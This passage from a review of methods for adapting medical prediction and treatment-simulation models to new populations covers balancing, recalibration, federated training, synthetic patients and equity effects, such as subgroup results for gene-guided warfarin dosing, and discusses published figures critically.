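Researchers also use weights to correct for how doctors choose treatments. If e is the chance that a given kind of patient receives the treatment, each treated patient counts 1/e times and each untreated patient 1/(1 − e) times. When doctors treat 2% of some kind of patient, each treated one counts as 50 people. When doctors treat none of them, there are no treated patients to weight. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (Barnard, Huling and Wolfson, 2025) explains that the usual estimates then become biased and unstable. Methods that require an exact match between treated and untreated patients often have no solution unless they allow negative weights, which signal extrapolation.

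Retargeting avoids the problem by estimating the effect in a different population where overlap holds. A common version, overlap weights, counts each kind of patient in proportion to e(1 − e), where e is the probability that doctors treat them. This product is 0.25 for patients whom doctors treat half the time, 0.02 for those they treat 2% of the time, and zero for those they always or never treat.

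In the stroke drug example, 30% of the clinic's patients are under 65, 50% are aged 65 to 80 and 20% are over 80. If doctors there give the drug to half of the youngest group, a fifth of the middle group and nobody over 80, and the benefits in the two younger groups are 10 and 4 points, the retargeted average is 6.9 points. This is a sound estimate for a population with nobody over 80 and nearly half its members under 65. The real clinic's average could be from 4 to 7 points, given the geriatricians' range for the oldest patients.

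This analysis gives no estimate for an 85-year-old, but a doctor who sees only "6.9 points" may apply it to her anyway. Retargeting tends to leave out patients whom doctors consider too frail for a drug or too ill to go without it, and trials often exclude these patients too. The published estimate also becomes more precise as retargeting removes them. A developer who uses retargeting should therefore describe the remaining population as prominently as the effect.

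As a compromise, Barnard and colleagues propose matching treated and untreated patients to each other on every characteristic, but to the original population only on some. If those include every characteristic that changes the treatment's effect, the estimated effect still applies to the original population. For instance, if a patient's ward affects who gets a drug but not how well it works, the mix of wards doesn't have to match the original population's. The method doesn't work for the stroke example, because age changes the treatment's effect there and no treated patients are over 80.

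### Balancing patients inside the model

Treatment simulations built from neural networks often correct for doctors' treatment choices within the model. One part of the network compresses a patient's history into a list of numbers, called a representation, and another part predicts the outcome from that list and a proposed treatment. Balancing means training the network so that the representations of treated and untreated patients look alike, as the patients themselves would in a randomised trial. In the usual adversarial version, developers train a second network to predict the treatment from the representation, and train the first to make those predictions inaccurate. They can also balance representations across hospitals or ethnic groups, which lowers the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' error bound.

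However, the facts that guide a doctor's choice of treatment often predict the outcome too. Doctors start vasopressors when blood pressure is falling, so a representation that doesn't reveal who received the drug may also omit the fall in blood pressure.

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, tested whether balancing was worth this loss. They compared two well-known models with and without balancing on simulated tumours, for which the outcome under every treatment is known. When treatment choices depended only weakly on the patient's condition, balancing made little difference. When they depended on it strongly, removing balancing cut one model's average error five steps ahead from 7.49 to 5.08, while the other model did about equally well either way.

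Balancing did not help even when prescribing habits changed between training and testing, where it should have been most useful. When trained on strongly biased treatment choices and tested on weakly biased ones, the first model had an error of 3.60 with balancing and 1.26 without it, although the error with balancing varied a lot between runs. Huang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the patients' original data from the representations. When bias was strong, the reconstructions were much worse with balancing, which supports the explanation that balancing discards useful information.

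### GITO and the withheld ethnic groups

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) proposed a gentler form of balancing, called GITO, in *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*. At each training step, GITO draws a random sample of representations from each treatment group and reduces the difference between the samples, without using a second network to predict the treatment.

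They tested it by withholding groups from training. The models learned from 3,560 white intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and then predicted blood pressure for Asian, African-descent and Latino patients there. In a separate test, models trained on the Boston data made predictions for Dutch patients. The table gives typical errors for predictions six hours ahead from the most accurate of three networks, with its original adversarial balancing and with GITO's. The last row shows results from an ordinary test in which training and test patients came from the same mix.

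| Test patients | Error with adversarial balancing | Error with GITO |
|---|---|---|
| Asian (119 patients) | 6.30 | 5.61 |
| African descent (383) | 6.55 | 6.00 |
| Latino (143) | 6.49 | 5.79 |
| Dutch | 13.65 | 12.87 |
| Boston, same mix as in training | 5.22 | 5.21 |

GITO had lower errors in all four transfers and made no difference in the ordinary test. The extra error relative to the ordinary test fell from about 1.1 to 0.4 for Asian patients and from 1.3 to 0.8 for patients of African descent.

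These gains are so small that few doctors would treat a patient differently because of them. The tables don't include units, but the figures are presumably in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and GITO's software uses a target range of 65 to 85. If the model predicts a pressure of 70 for an Asian patient and its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that the true value is below 65 is 21% with the older method and 19% with GITO. For a Dutch patient with the same prediction, the chances are 36% and 35%.

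The Dutch errors are a bigger concern. The same network trained on Dutch patients with GITO still had an error of 11.98, so moving from Boston explains only a small part of the 12.87. The Dutch errors were also nearly twice as large one hour ahead as two hours ahead, even for networks trained on Dutch data, although forecasts normally get less accurate further ahead. Something in the data or the scoring may be distorting these figures.

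It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from GITO's form of balancing, because the two columns compare two ways of balancing and the tables include no version without it. Zhang and colleagues did test a version without balancing on simulated tumours with strongly biased treatment choices. The average error was 4.15 with adversarial balancing, 3.26 with no balancing and 3.23 with GITO. Nearly all of the gain in that test came from dropping the adversarial method, as Huang and colleagues' results would suggest, so training without balancing might have done as well as GITO for the withheld ethnic groups.

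The choice of network mattered much more than the type of balancing. The other two networks had errors of about 11 to 13 for the same ethnic groups, and GITO changed these by at most 0.4.

All the patients in the ethnicity test also came from one hospital, with the same equipment and record-keeping, so the test was easier than a move to a clinic where the withheld group forms the majority. The tests on real patients checked only GITO's forecasts, not its treatment simulations.

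### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, in which each group counts according to its size. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses a different goal for patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. With L_g(f) for the average error of model f in group g, the goal is

minimise, over all models f, the largest of L₁(f), L₂(f), …

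Suppose one model is wrong for 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and another is wrong for 14% and 20%. With 950 patients in A and 50 in B, the average errors are 11% and 14.3%, so ordinary training selects the first model, while training for the worst-off group selects the second. Whether to make predictions worse for 950 people to improve them for 50 is partly an ethical question, and the answer may depend on how much harm a wrong prediction does in each group.

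Gains from robust training vary widely. In a non-medical test with a severe shift, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 8% with ordinary training to 56% with robust training. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) found much less benefit when robust methods had to work without group labels. It used five non-medical datasets arranged in tables, as many health records are. An ordinary neural network averaged 44.7 in the worst-off group, and three robust methods averaged 43.2, 45.6 and 47.8. All three scored 2 to 3 points lower overall than the ordinary network. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, averaged 46.0 in the worst-off group with no loss of overall accuracy.

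A better ordinary model can also help the worst-off group. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reran ordinary training with a stronger base model on nine datasets from a 2023 benchmark. Accuracy in the worst-off group rose by 5 to 34 points on six of them and changed by about 2 points or less on the other three. A robust method should therefore be compared with the best ordinary model available, because a weak baseline can make it look far more useful than it is.

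Training a model to do well for its worst-off group protects only groups that developers have identified, and only if the members in the training data resemble the people the model is later used for. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group in a set of bird photographs. Most existing methods then lost notable accuracy in the worst-off group. The medical equivalent would be a model trained to do well for "Asian or Asian British" participants in UK Biobank, who are mostly not Bangladeshi, and then used in a Bangladeshi neighbourhood.

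### Learning relations that hold across hospitals

Another approach compares hospitals to find which relations are stable across them. Vasopressors raise blood pressure everywhere, but how strongly their use predicts death depends on when local doctors start them. A model that relies on the drugs' effect on blood pressure should work better in a new population than one that relies on their association with death.

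Early tests were discouraging. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared eight methods for generalising to new sites and found that they did not consistently beat ordinary training on real chest X-rays. Results for everyday images were similar. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists accuracies of 60.6% for both ordinary and worst-group training, and 58.0% for invariant risk minimisation, which searches for stable relations. The best of the other established methods scored about 2 points more than ordinary training.

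A newer and much larger study had somewhat better results. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used nine databases with 400,000 intensive care patients from the United States, Europe and China. Their method minimises

Σ over databases [ sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × n × (average error)² ]

where n is the number of observations in the database. With γ = 1 this is ordinary training. A larger γ penalises a model that predicts too high on average in one database and too low in another, so the model relies less on whatever causes the difference. For models based on straight lines, theory guarantees protection against shifts that resemble the differences among the training databases but are larger. It promises nothing about a kind of difference that the training databases don't contain.

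Londschien and colleagues predicted creatinine a day ahead in databases they had left out of training. With decision trees, the method lowered the mean squared error by about 1% in four databases and about 3% in a Chinese children's hospital, the least similar database. A 3% fall in squared error lowers the typical error by only about 1.5%. The team argues that the gains matter more than they seem to, because in some databases a hospital would need about twice as many of its own patients to match them. For the Chinese children, though, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients did as well as one trained on the large outside databases.

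Choosing γ is also difficult without outcomes from the new hospital. The team's standard procedure leaves out one training database at a time and picks the value that works best on average. It usually chose values between 1 and 4, which were too small for the most unusual hospitals, so the patients with the most to gain would have received only part of the benefit. Many datasets could not support the method at all, because clinical data often lack reliable labels for where or how they were collected (*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, 2026).

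### Synthetic patients

If a group is small, developers can train a generator on the available patients and use it to produce more. But the generator can learn what is distinctive about group B only from group B's 50 patients.

Suppose 2 of the 50 had a bad reaction to a drug. The observed rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. A generator that reproduced this rate exactly would produce about 36 reactions among 900 synthetic patients. An analyst who treated all 950 patients as real would calculate an interval of roughly 3% to 5%. A true rate of 10% would be consistent with the real data, but the enlarged data would appear to rule it out.

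A generator can fail in two ways with so few examples. It may memorise them and produce near copies, so that one patient's accidental features become common in the group. Or it may fill the gaps with patterns from the majority, producing patients who are labelled as group B but have group A's physiology. A simulation trained on these patients could look well tested for group B while having learned almost nothing about it.

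Generators also tend to reproduce the imbalance in their training data. *MedEqualizer* (2025) tested this on intensive care records grouped by age, race and sex. After the researchers enlarged the small groups and trained a generator on the expanded data, the number of highly under-represented groups in its output fell only from 21 to 16.

Synthetic patients can help when the generator can draw on relevant information from elsewhere, such as other datasets or a combination of patterns from larger groups. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) found that synthetic ultrasound images of neck arteries improved a model's age estimates for people under 45 and people 60 or over, two groups that were rare in the real dataset.

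Better accuracy for a small group doesn't always narrow the gap between groups. Chen (2026), in *BenchX*, reports that adding synthetic data to the training of a cancer detection model raised its sensitivity (the share of cancers it found) at every age. Sensitivity rose from 41.7% to 60.4% in patients aged 20 to 40 and from 69.8% to 95.1% in patients over 80, so the gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew from 28 to 35 percentage points. Reporting only the gap would hide the improvement for younger patients.

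Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a generator can depict groups missing from its training data. They removed 16 combinations of age, sex and race from a set of chest X-rays, eight at a time, and trained three generators on the rest. Their own generator, CompDiff, learns age, sex and race separately and then combines them. Its images were statistically closest to the real ones for all 16 missing groups. Two radiologists who did not know each image's source rated CompDiff's images 4.17 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.13 and 2.36 for the other generators' images and 4.92 for real ones.

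This is impressive, but the generator's training data included each of the missing group's traits separately. In the test on Asian men over 80, it still included other Asian patients, other men and other people over 80. The approach works if the effects of the traits add up, or if other groups show how the traits interact. It would not help with a trait found only in the missing group, and the experiment did not test a race that was wholly absent from the training data. X-rays also show anatomy at one moment, whereas a patient simulation has to get the rates of future events right, and realistic-looking records can have the wrong rates.

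The images were less clearly useful for training other models. Classifiers trained only on CompDiff's images had an average AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.785 for those trained on another generator's images. Mixing synthetic images with real ones gave no consistent advantage.

Synthetic patients may be more useful for checking a model than for training it. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) proposes generating large test groups by age, sex and ethnicity, so that auditors don't have to rely on a few real patients. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with one X-ray classifier, using a separate set of 28,174 real images as the reference. For the nine rarest groups, the AUROC estimated from synthetic images was off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.074 for a test set with 6 to 47 real images per group. For the nine largest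 groups, the real images gave the better estimate, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for the synthetic images.

For Asian women aged 60 to 80, the estimated AUROC was 0.878 from 51 real images and 0.777 from the synthetic images. The reference value, from 211 real images, was 0.783. Without those 211 images, an auditor could not have told which estimate was more accurate.

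## Corrections that use data from the new population

Once a clinic has outcome data for some of its own patients, it can correct a simulation directly and check whether the correction worked. The simplest corrections estimate one or two numbers from this data, and the most demanding retrain much of the model.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts predicted risks to match the outcomes at a new clinic. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 10% risk of a heart attack, and 20% of them have one. Statisticians make the correction in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of the event divided by the chance of no event. The predicted odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the observed odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Their natural logarithms differ by 0.81, so the clinic adds 0.81 to the log-odds of each new prediction. A predicted risk of 30% becomes 49%, and a risk of 2% becomes 4.4%.

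This repairs the level of risk but leaves the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The same is true of logistic recalibration, which estimates two numbers, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains:

log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(old)

The intercept a shifts all the predictions, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. A slope below 1 means the original predictions were too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a risk of 10% becomes 18% and a risk of 90% becomes 82%.

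Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, tested a model that predicts death within five years of diagnosis. They fitted it to 55,593 English patients diagnosed from 2004 to September 2012 and tested it on three groups diagnosed by the end of 2014: 10,907 patients across England, 1,492 in London and 235 in the North East. The AUC was about 0.8 in every group. The average error in risk ranged from almost nothing to 0.46 in log-odds, about the gap between a risk of 20% and one of 28%. Updating only the intercept generally brought this error close to zero, while weighting the original patients by their resemblance to the new ones gave less consistent results.

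A single shift can be estimated from relatively few local patients, but 100 can still leave it imprecise. If 20 of those 100 have a heart attack, the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from 0.32 to 1.30, so the corrected figure for the patient whose original figure was 30% could be anywhere from 37% to 61%. With 200 heart attacks among 1,000 patients, it would be between 45% and 53%. The clinic also has to wait for the outcomes. Nobody could know the five-year death rate of patients diagnosed in December 2014 until December 2019.

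Recalibration works well when only the level or spread of a model's predicted risks is wrong. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that adjusting both improved calibration overall and across patient subgroups in a New York health system. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* had less success in resource-limited settings. One of its models was developed on data in which 3.2% of children with pneumonia died, compared with 8.1% in the data used to update it and 9.6% in the data used to test it. Even after updating, none of the models would have substantially improved decisions about whom to treat, probably because the same symptoms and measurements implied different risks in different populations. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using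 clustered data*, a reporting guideline, notes that researchers may then have to re-estimate the effect of each predictor. That takes more data, and *Learning from drops* advises choosing how much to update the model partly by how much data the site has.

Recalibrating a patient's predicted risk doesn't change the simulated futures it was calculated from. If 30% of a patient's futures contain a heart attack and the corrected risk is 49%, a developer could give those futures a weight of 1.63 and the others a weight of 0.73. The heart attack rate would then match the corrected risk, but whatever follows a heart attack in those futures would still reflect the original training cohort.

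A corrected starting risk also improves the estimated benefit of a drug whose relative effect is known. But routine local outcomes can't show whether that relative effect holds at this clinic, because its doctors chose whom to treat. Testing that would take a local trial, or a correction that combines the clinic's records with data from a trial done elsewhere.

### Looking for the cause first

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that researchers should find out why a model's predicted risks are wrong before adjusting them. In their hypothetical example, Hospital B recalibrates Hospital A's model of cancer recurrence, but the predictions are wrong because the two hospitals examine tumour samples differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the original model will soon work better than the recalibrated one at both hospitals.

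Knowing the cause of an error can also help at sites that have no data yet. Research studies of prostate cancer tend to record every affected relative, while clinics mostly record striking cases, such as a close relative who had aggressive cancer when young. A recorded family history therefore implies a higher risk in a clinic than in a study. A developer who understands this can anticipate the error at any clinic that takes family histories the same way.

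The Framingham model of heart disease, developed in a mostly white population, overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. Researchers adjusted its predictions for these groups without explaining the errors. Swaminathan and colleagues, who cite these examples, point out that changing the intercept for one ethnic group amounts to adding race to the model, which most researchers would want a causal reason to do.

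Their argument is persuasive for errors that come from record-keeping or from practices about to change. It is weaker when patients need decisions now and the cause of an error could take years to establish. A clinic whose patients have twice the predicted number of heart attacks should probably correct the prediction and investigate at the same time.

### Fine-tuning and local examples

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on local patients, so it can change how the model ranks them, as it did for PULSE-ICU at new hospitals. With very little data, though, a large model can memorise chance details of a few cases.

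*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes moving a model that measures a fetus's head on ultrasound images from hospital equipment to a cheap handheld probe. The researchers fine-tuned the model on images from the new device. Training on very few images made the measurements worse. Accuracy improved steadily with more images, but the adapted model never beat the original. The study had only 18 patients and could not have detected an improvement smaller than about 3 mm.

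The original model also had little error to correct. Its measurements differed from a person's tracings of the same images by 9.49 mm, while the tracings differed from the hospital record by 10.44 mm. If the hospital record is that inaccurate, training on it cannot make the model much more accurate.

A model already trained on many health records may need fewer local cases. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) adapted a general model to predict new diagnoses at Stanford, using small, equal numbers of local patients with and without each diagnosis. The adapted model outperformed a similar-sized model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients at nearly every number of examples. When American training data were limited, adding records from Taiwan's national health insurance system helped more than repeating the American records.

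Another approach leaves the model unchanged and gives it local patients to compare with each new one. *M2PFN* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Alzheimer's disease. The model uses a person's brain scan and other data, along with a set of reference patients whose diagnoses are known, to classify the person as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's. It diagnoses their present condition and does not simulate their future. The team trained it on ADNI, a research cohort from which they used 2,240 people, and tested it on two other cohorts. The table compares its results when the reference patients came from ADNI and when they came from the new cohort.

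| Test cohort | Measure | ADNI patients as examples | Local patients as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 (1,163 people) | Average AUC | 0.700 | 0.808 |
| OASIS-3 | AUC for mild impairment | 0.527 | 0.734 |
| SCAN (1,117 people) | Average AUC | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| SCAN | AUC for mild impairment | 0.520 | 0.607 |

With ADNI examples, the model could barely detect mild impairment in either cohort, and local examples helped most with that diagnosis. The model also predicted scores on a memory and thinking test. In SCAN, which used a different test from ADNI's, local examples raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.37 to 0.64, which rescaling the predictions could not have done.

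These gains are large and required no retraining. But each cohort had more than 1,100 people, diagnosed by specialists, to divide between examples and test patients. A small clinic would have far fewer examples and probably less reliable diagnoses.

### Combining models from several places

A hospital that has several models, each trained elsewhere, can use local outcomes to decide how much weight to give each one. This requires less data than building a new model.

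*Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (Dong, Zhao and Lu, 2026) combines four models to identify patients who died in a Boston hospital after treatment in its heart and vascular intensive care unit. The unit supplied about 11,356 samples, of which 3.8% were deaths. The paper scores the models on AUPRC, which is higher when more of the patients a model flags did die. Random guessing would score about 0.038.

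The combination scored 0.664, compared with 0.649 for the best single model, which the team had trained in another unit and fine-tuned in the heart unit. That gap is less than half the variation between repeated runs, and the combination's AUROC was lower (0.945 against 0.962). The benefit of using data from other units is clearer. A model trained only in the heart unit scored 0.566, about the same as two models trained in other units on none of its patients.

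The test was also easy because the models used discharge summaries. Doctors write these at the end of a stay and describe its outcome, so a model could sometimes find the patient's death stated in the text. The study is evidence about how to combine models, but not about how well they would forecast deaths.

### Federated training

In federated training, hospitals build one model without pooling their records. Each trains a copy on its own patients' records and sends the copy's internal numbers to a central server. The server averages these numbers across hospitals and returns the result, and the hospitals repeat the process.

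In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), Burkhart, Solo and colleagues tried this with 122,251 intensive care stays: 22,000 from the University of Chicago, 65,756 from Northwestern Medicine and 34,495 from a Boston hospital. African Americans made up 55% of the University of Chicago's patients, 12% of Northwestern's and 7% of Boston's. The models summarised each patient's first day, and simple classifiers then used the summaries to predict 12 later events, including death and the need for a ventilator. The table gives the average AUC.

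| Type of model | Trained and tested at one site | Trained at one site, tested at another | Trained on pooled data from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Generative event model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

Federated training performed almost as well as pooling the hospitals' data. In a version with shorter training, the better of two averaging methods scored 0.010 to 0.019 below a pooled model, and 5 to 10 rounds of averaging were enough. But federated training barely helped hospitals that already had plenty of records. Compared with a model trained on all of a hospital's own data, the federated model scored 0.001 higher at the University of Chicago, 0.002 lower at Northwestern and 0.008 lower in Boston.

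When local patients were few, a model trained at the other two sites generally beat one built from scratch on local data. The local model caught up after about 3,000 training examples, although the number varied by hospital and by measure. A few thousand is a reasonable guide for intensive care, where many of the events are common. Fully trained local models also outperformed RAVEN at Stanford, which fits this pattern. Far fewer can be enough at a very unusual hospital. At the Chinese children's hospital, training on fewer than 100 local patients worked as well as training on the large outside databases.

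### More patients or better methods

In Burkhart and colleagues' results, improving the method appeared to help more than adding patients, though the comparison is rough. Pooling the three health systems' records raised the generative model's average AUC by 0.006, while longer training on the same records raised it by 0.023. At an unfamiliar hospital, the generative model beat decision trees by 0.070.

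The last figure may overstate how well the method works. The team seems to have fitted the final classifiers on each hospital's own outcomes, even when the generative model came from elsewhere. If so, the generative approach used local outcome data that the decision trees didn't have.

In the Alzheimer's study, the choice of example patients mattered more than the choice of model. Replacing ADNI's examples with local ones raised M2PFN's average AUC by 0.108 in OASIS-3 and 0.039 in SCAN. With local examples, M2PFN beat an earlier model of the same type by only 0.018 in OASIS-3 and 0.021 in SCAN.

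The two results are compatible because the extra patients came from different places. Burkhart and colleagues added patients from other hospitals to sites that already had thousands of their own, while the Alzheimer's team added people from the cohort it was trying to predict. Local patients with known outcomes seem to help much more than the same number from elsewhere. However, both results are averages over everyone tested, so they don't show how much a rare group would benefit if researchers recruited more of its members.

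### HeartSteps: adjusting to a described population

Some researchers need a simulation before the first local patient has enrolled. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, uses an algorithm to decide when to send each suggestion. Its developers would like to compare algorithms on simulated participants before each new trial. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a simulation for this purpose in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*. It generates a week of hourly step counts from a person's questionnaire answers and is meant to reproduce a group's behaviour rather than forecast an individual's.

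They built it in three steps:

1. They trained the model on 1,507 members of All of Us who wore activity trackers and received no suggestions.
2. They fine-tuned it on 113 heart patients from two earlier HeartSteps trials in Seattle, changing only 1.6% of its internal numbers.
3. They adjusted its output to a written description of the next trial's participants, who were inactive, overweight adults in greater Los Angeles.

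For the third step, a language model played the part of a scientist. It read the entry criteria and the earlier trials' results, then predicted how the new group would spread its walking over the day. The simulation then favours weeks that fit this prediction. If p(s) is the original probability of a week of step counts s, the adjusted probability is

p̃(s) ∝ p(s) × exp(γ⟨v, s⟩)

Here v is the predicted average minus the simulation's own average for each hour, and ⟨v, s⟩ is the sum of each hour's steps multiplied by that difference. Weeks with more walking in the hours predicted to be busier than in the simulation therefore become more likely. The number γ sets how much to trust the prediction, and the team fixed it at 1.

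The team compared simulated weeks with data from participants in the Los Angeles trial, which had already run from 2020 to 2022. In the first two columns of numbers, lower is better. The last column is the variation between simulated people divided by the variation between real people, so 1 is ideal.

| Simulation | Distance from real days | Error in length of active spells | Variation between people |
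|---|---|---|---|
| All of Us only | 9.60 | 1.89 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned on the Seattle trials | 8.43 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Then adjusted to the description | 8.34 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on the Los Angeles trial itself | 8.44 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Closest simpler simulator | 8.62 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Real Los Angeles data | 8.30 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

The adjusted simulation did about as well as one that had learned from the Los Angeles participants, even though it used none of their data. But most of the improvement in simulated days came from fine-tuning on the Seattle trials. The description clearly improved the active spells, barely changed the days, and made the hour-to-hour pattern somewhat less accurate. In an earlier test, the team simulated the Seattle patients using only All of Us and a description, and a simple method that reused real hours from All of Us produced more realistic days than the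 simulation did.

The simulated people also varied less than a third as much as real participants in how long they stayed active. The simulation got the direction of all six demographic differences right, such as employed people walking more than unemployed people, but some groups were tiny, including one education group with three members in Los Angeles.

The language model wrongly predicted a quiet morning, whereas the real participants had an early peak in activity. Xu and colleagues say it correctly predicted a less active group, but in their summary the Los Angeles participants took slightly more steps per recorded hour than the Seattle patients (350 against 329), perhaps because of when people wore their trackers. The model's training data may also have included information about how the pandemic changed daily routines, which a scientist planning the trial in early 2020 could not have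 had.

The test shows little about how well the method simulates the effects of treatment. In the simulation, the walking suggestions changed weekly steps by only 0.02%, and the team says it cannot guarantee that the model recovers true causal effects. The team also tested the full method on only one change of population within one programme, and calls its generalisation beyond HeartSteps "a hypothesis to test rather than an established result".

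### Small groups and incomplete records

The groups that most need a correction usually have the fewest records to base it on. Suppose a clinic has 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B. The model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, which is right for group A, but the true risk in group B is 20%. Across the clinic, 11% of patients have the event, so a single recalibration raises everyone's predicted risk to 11%. The average prediction then matches the clinic's event rate, but the prediction for group B is still far too low. A separate correction for group B would rest on about 20 events, so its 95% interval would be wide, from 0.32 to 1.30 on the log-odds scale.

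Small hospitals have the same problem. Swaminathan and colleagues note that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. Even a five-bed unit that was always full would treat about 460 patients a year if each stayed four days, so it would need more than six years to reach 3,000 patients.

Federated training could be more useful for small groups than its average results suggest. Asian patients made up 2% to 4% of the patients in Burkhart and colleagues' study, or roughly 440 at the University of Chicago, 2,600 at Northwestern and 1,000 in Boston. Each site had fewer than 3,000, but the total was about 4,000. Sharing a model could therefore improve a hospital's predictions for these patients even if it doesn't improve them on average, though only a test within the group could confirm it.

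More records do not help if they all have the same gaps. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients develop diabetes, but half of them never have the blood test that would reveal it, so the clinic records a rate of only 10%. A model that correctly predicts 20% will seem to predict twice the actual rate. Recalibration would subtract 0.81 from every patient's log-odds, which would lower a correct prediction of 49% to 30%. The recalibrated model would match the clinic's records but leave out the patients the clinic failed to diagnose. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, a review of prediction models in cancer care, warns that local calibration can embed inequalities in care and outcomes in this way.

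A model can also learn the same gaps in less obvious ways during fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) shows that sicker patients in intensive care have more tests and more notes, and its model is designed to use this pattern. But few tests can mean good health in a well-staffed intensive care unit and poor access to care in an understaffed clinic. If the clinic's records of outcomes are also incomplete, they may never show that the model mistook poor access for good health.

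A clinic can avoid this by measuring the outcome itself in a random sample of patients, whether or not their doctors ordered a test. If it tested 200 people for diabetes and 40 had it, the result would show that the 10% in its records was wrong, and the clinic would have no reason to correct the original model.

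## Effects on treatment decisions and on equity

A wrong prediction harms a patient only if it changes her treatment. Suppose doctors offer a drug that prevents heart attacks to anyone with a predicted ten-year risk of 10% or more, and the model predicts only two thirds of the true risk for members of one group. Members with true risks between 10% and 15% then get predictions below 10% and are not offered the drug. The error does not affect treatment for a member whose true risk is 30%, because her predicted risk of 20% still qualifies her, or for one whose true risk is 6%, because she would not qualify even with a correct prediction.

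How much patients are harmed by wrongly missing treatment depends on why the threshold is 10%. Suppose the drug prevents 30% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 3% of the people who take it, so its benefit and harm are equal at a heart attack risk of 10%. If the model wrongly excludes 400 people with an average risk of 12.5%, they have 15 more heart attacks but 12 fewer side effects. If the drug is instead almost harmless and the health service set the threshold to save money, they have 15 more heart attacks and avoid almost no side effects.

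Prediction errors for one group do more damage when places in a treatment program are limited. A clinic with enough nurses for 100 patients might choose those with the highest predicted risk. If the predictions for one group are a third too low, its members need a true risk 1.5 times as high as everyone else's to be chosen, and healthier people from other groups take their places.

A treatment simulation can also be wrong about a treatment's effects. TWICE failed to show harm from treatments that doctors would avoid, so a doctor who trusted it could choose the wrong drug even for a patient whose risk it predicted correctly.

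### What is known from care

Few simulations are used widely enough for these errors to show up in patients' outcomes. Silva and Vale (2025), in *Digital Twins in Personalized Medicine*, found that most medical digital twins were still in pilot projects or experiments. They describe a retrospective study of 260 patients with a type of pacemaker, where the model's predictions matched the results in over 70% of cases. They also report that trials of HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan, found fewer unnecessary invasive procedures. These results are for all patients together, so they don't show whether the tools help some groups less than others. The pacemaker study also compared predictions with what happened, which doesn't show whether patients did better because their doctors had a simulation.

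Most of the evidence about particular groups comes from simpler tools, such as the drug-dosing formula, health-spending forecast and genetic test described below. None of these simulates a patient's future, but a simulation could go wrong in the same ways.

### Gene-guided warfarin dosing

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose varies a lot between people, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose using a blood test called the INR, whose result should usually be between 2 and 3. Part of the variation in dose is genetic, so researchers developed formulas that predict each patient's dose from a few genetic variants, age, body size and other characteristics.

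In *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013) tested this approach in COAG, a trial of 1,015 patients at 18 American centres. They randomly assigned each patient to a dosing formula for the first five days, either one that used genetic data or one that didn't. Neither patients nor doctors knew the dose. The table shows the share of time that patients' INR was in the target range from day 4 or 5 to day 28. The differences are adjusted for race and treatment centre.

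| Patients | With genetic data | Without genetic data | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (955) | 45.2% | 45.4% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Black (255) | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 (−15.0 to −2.0) |
| Others (700) | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 (−1.0 to 6.6) |

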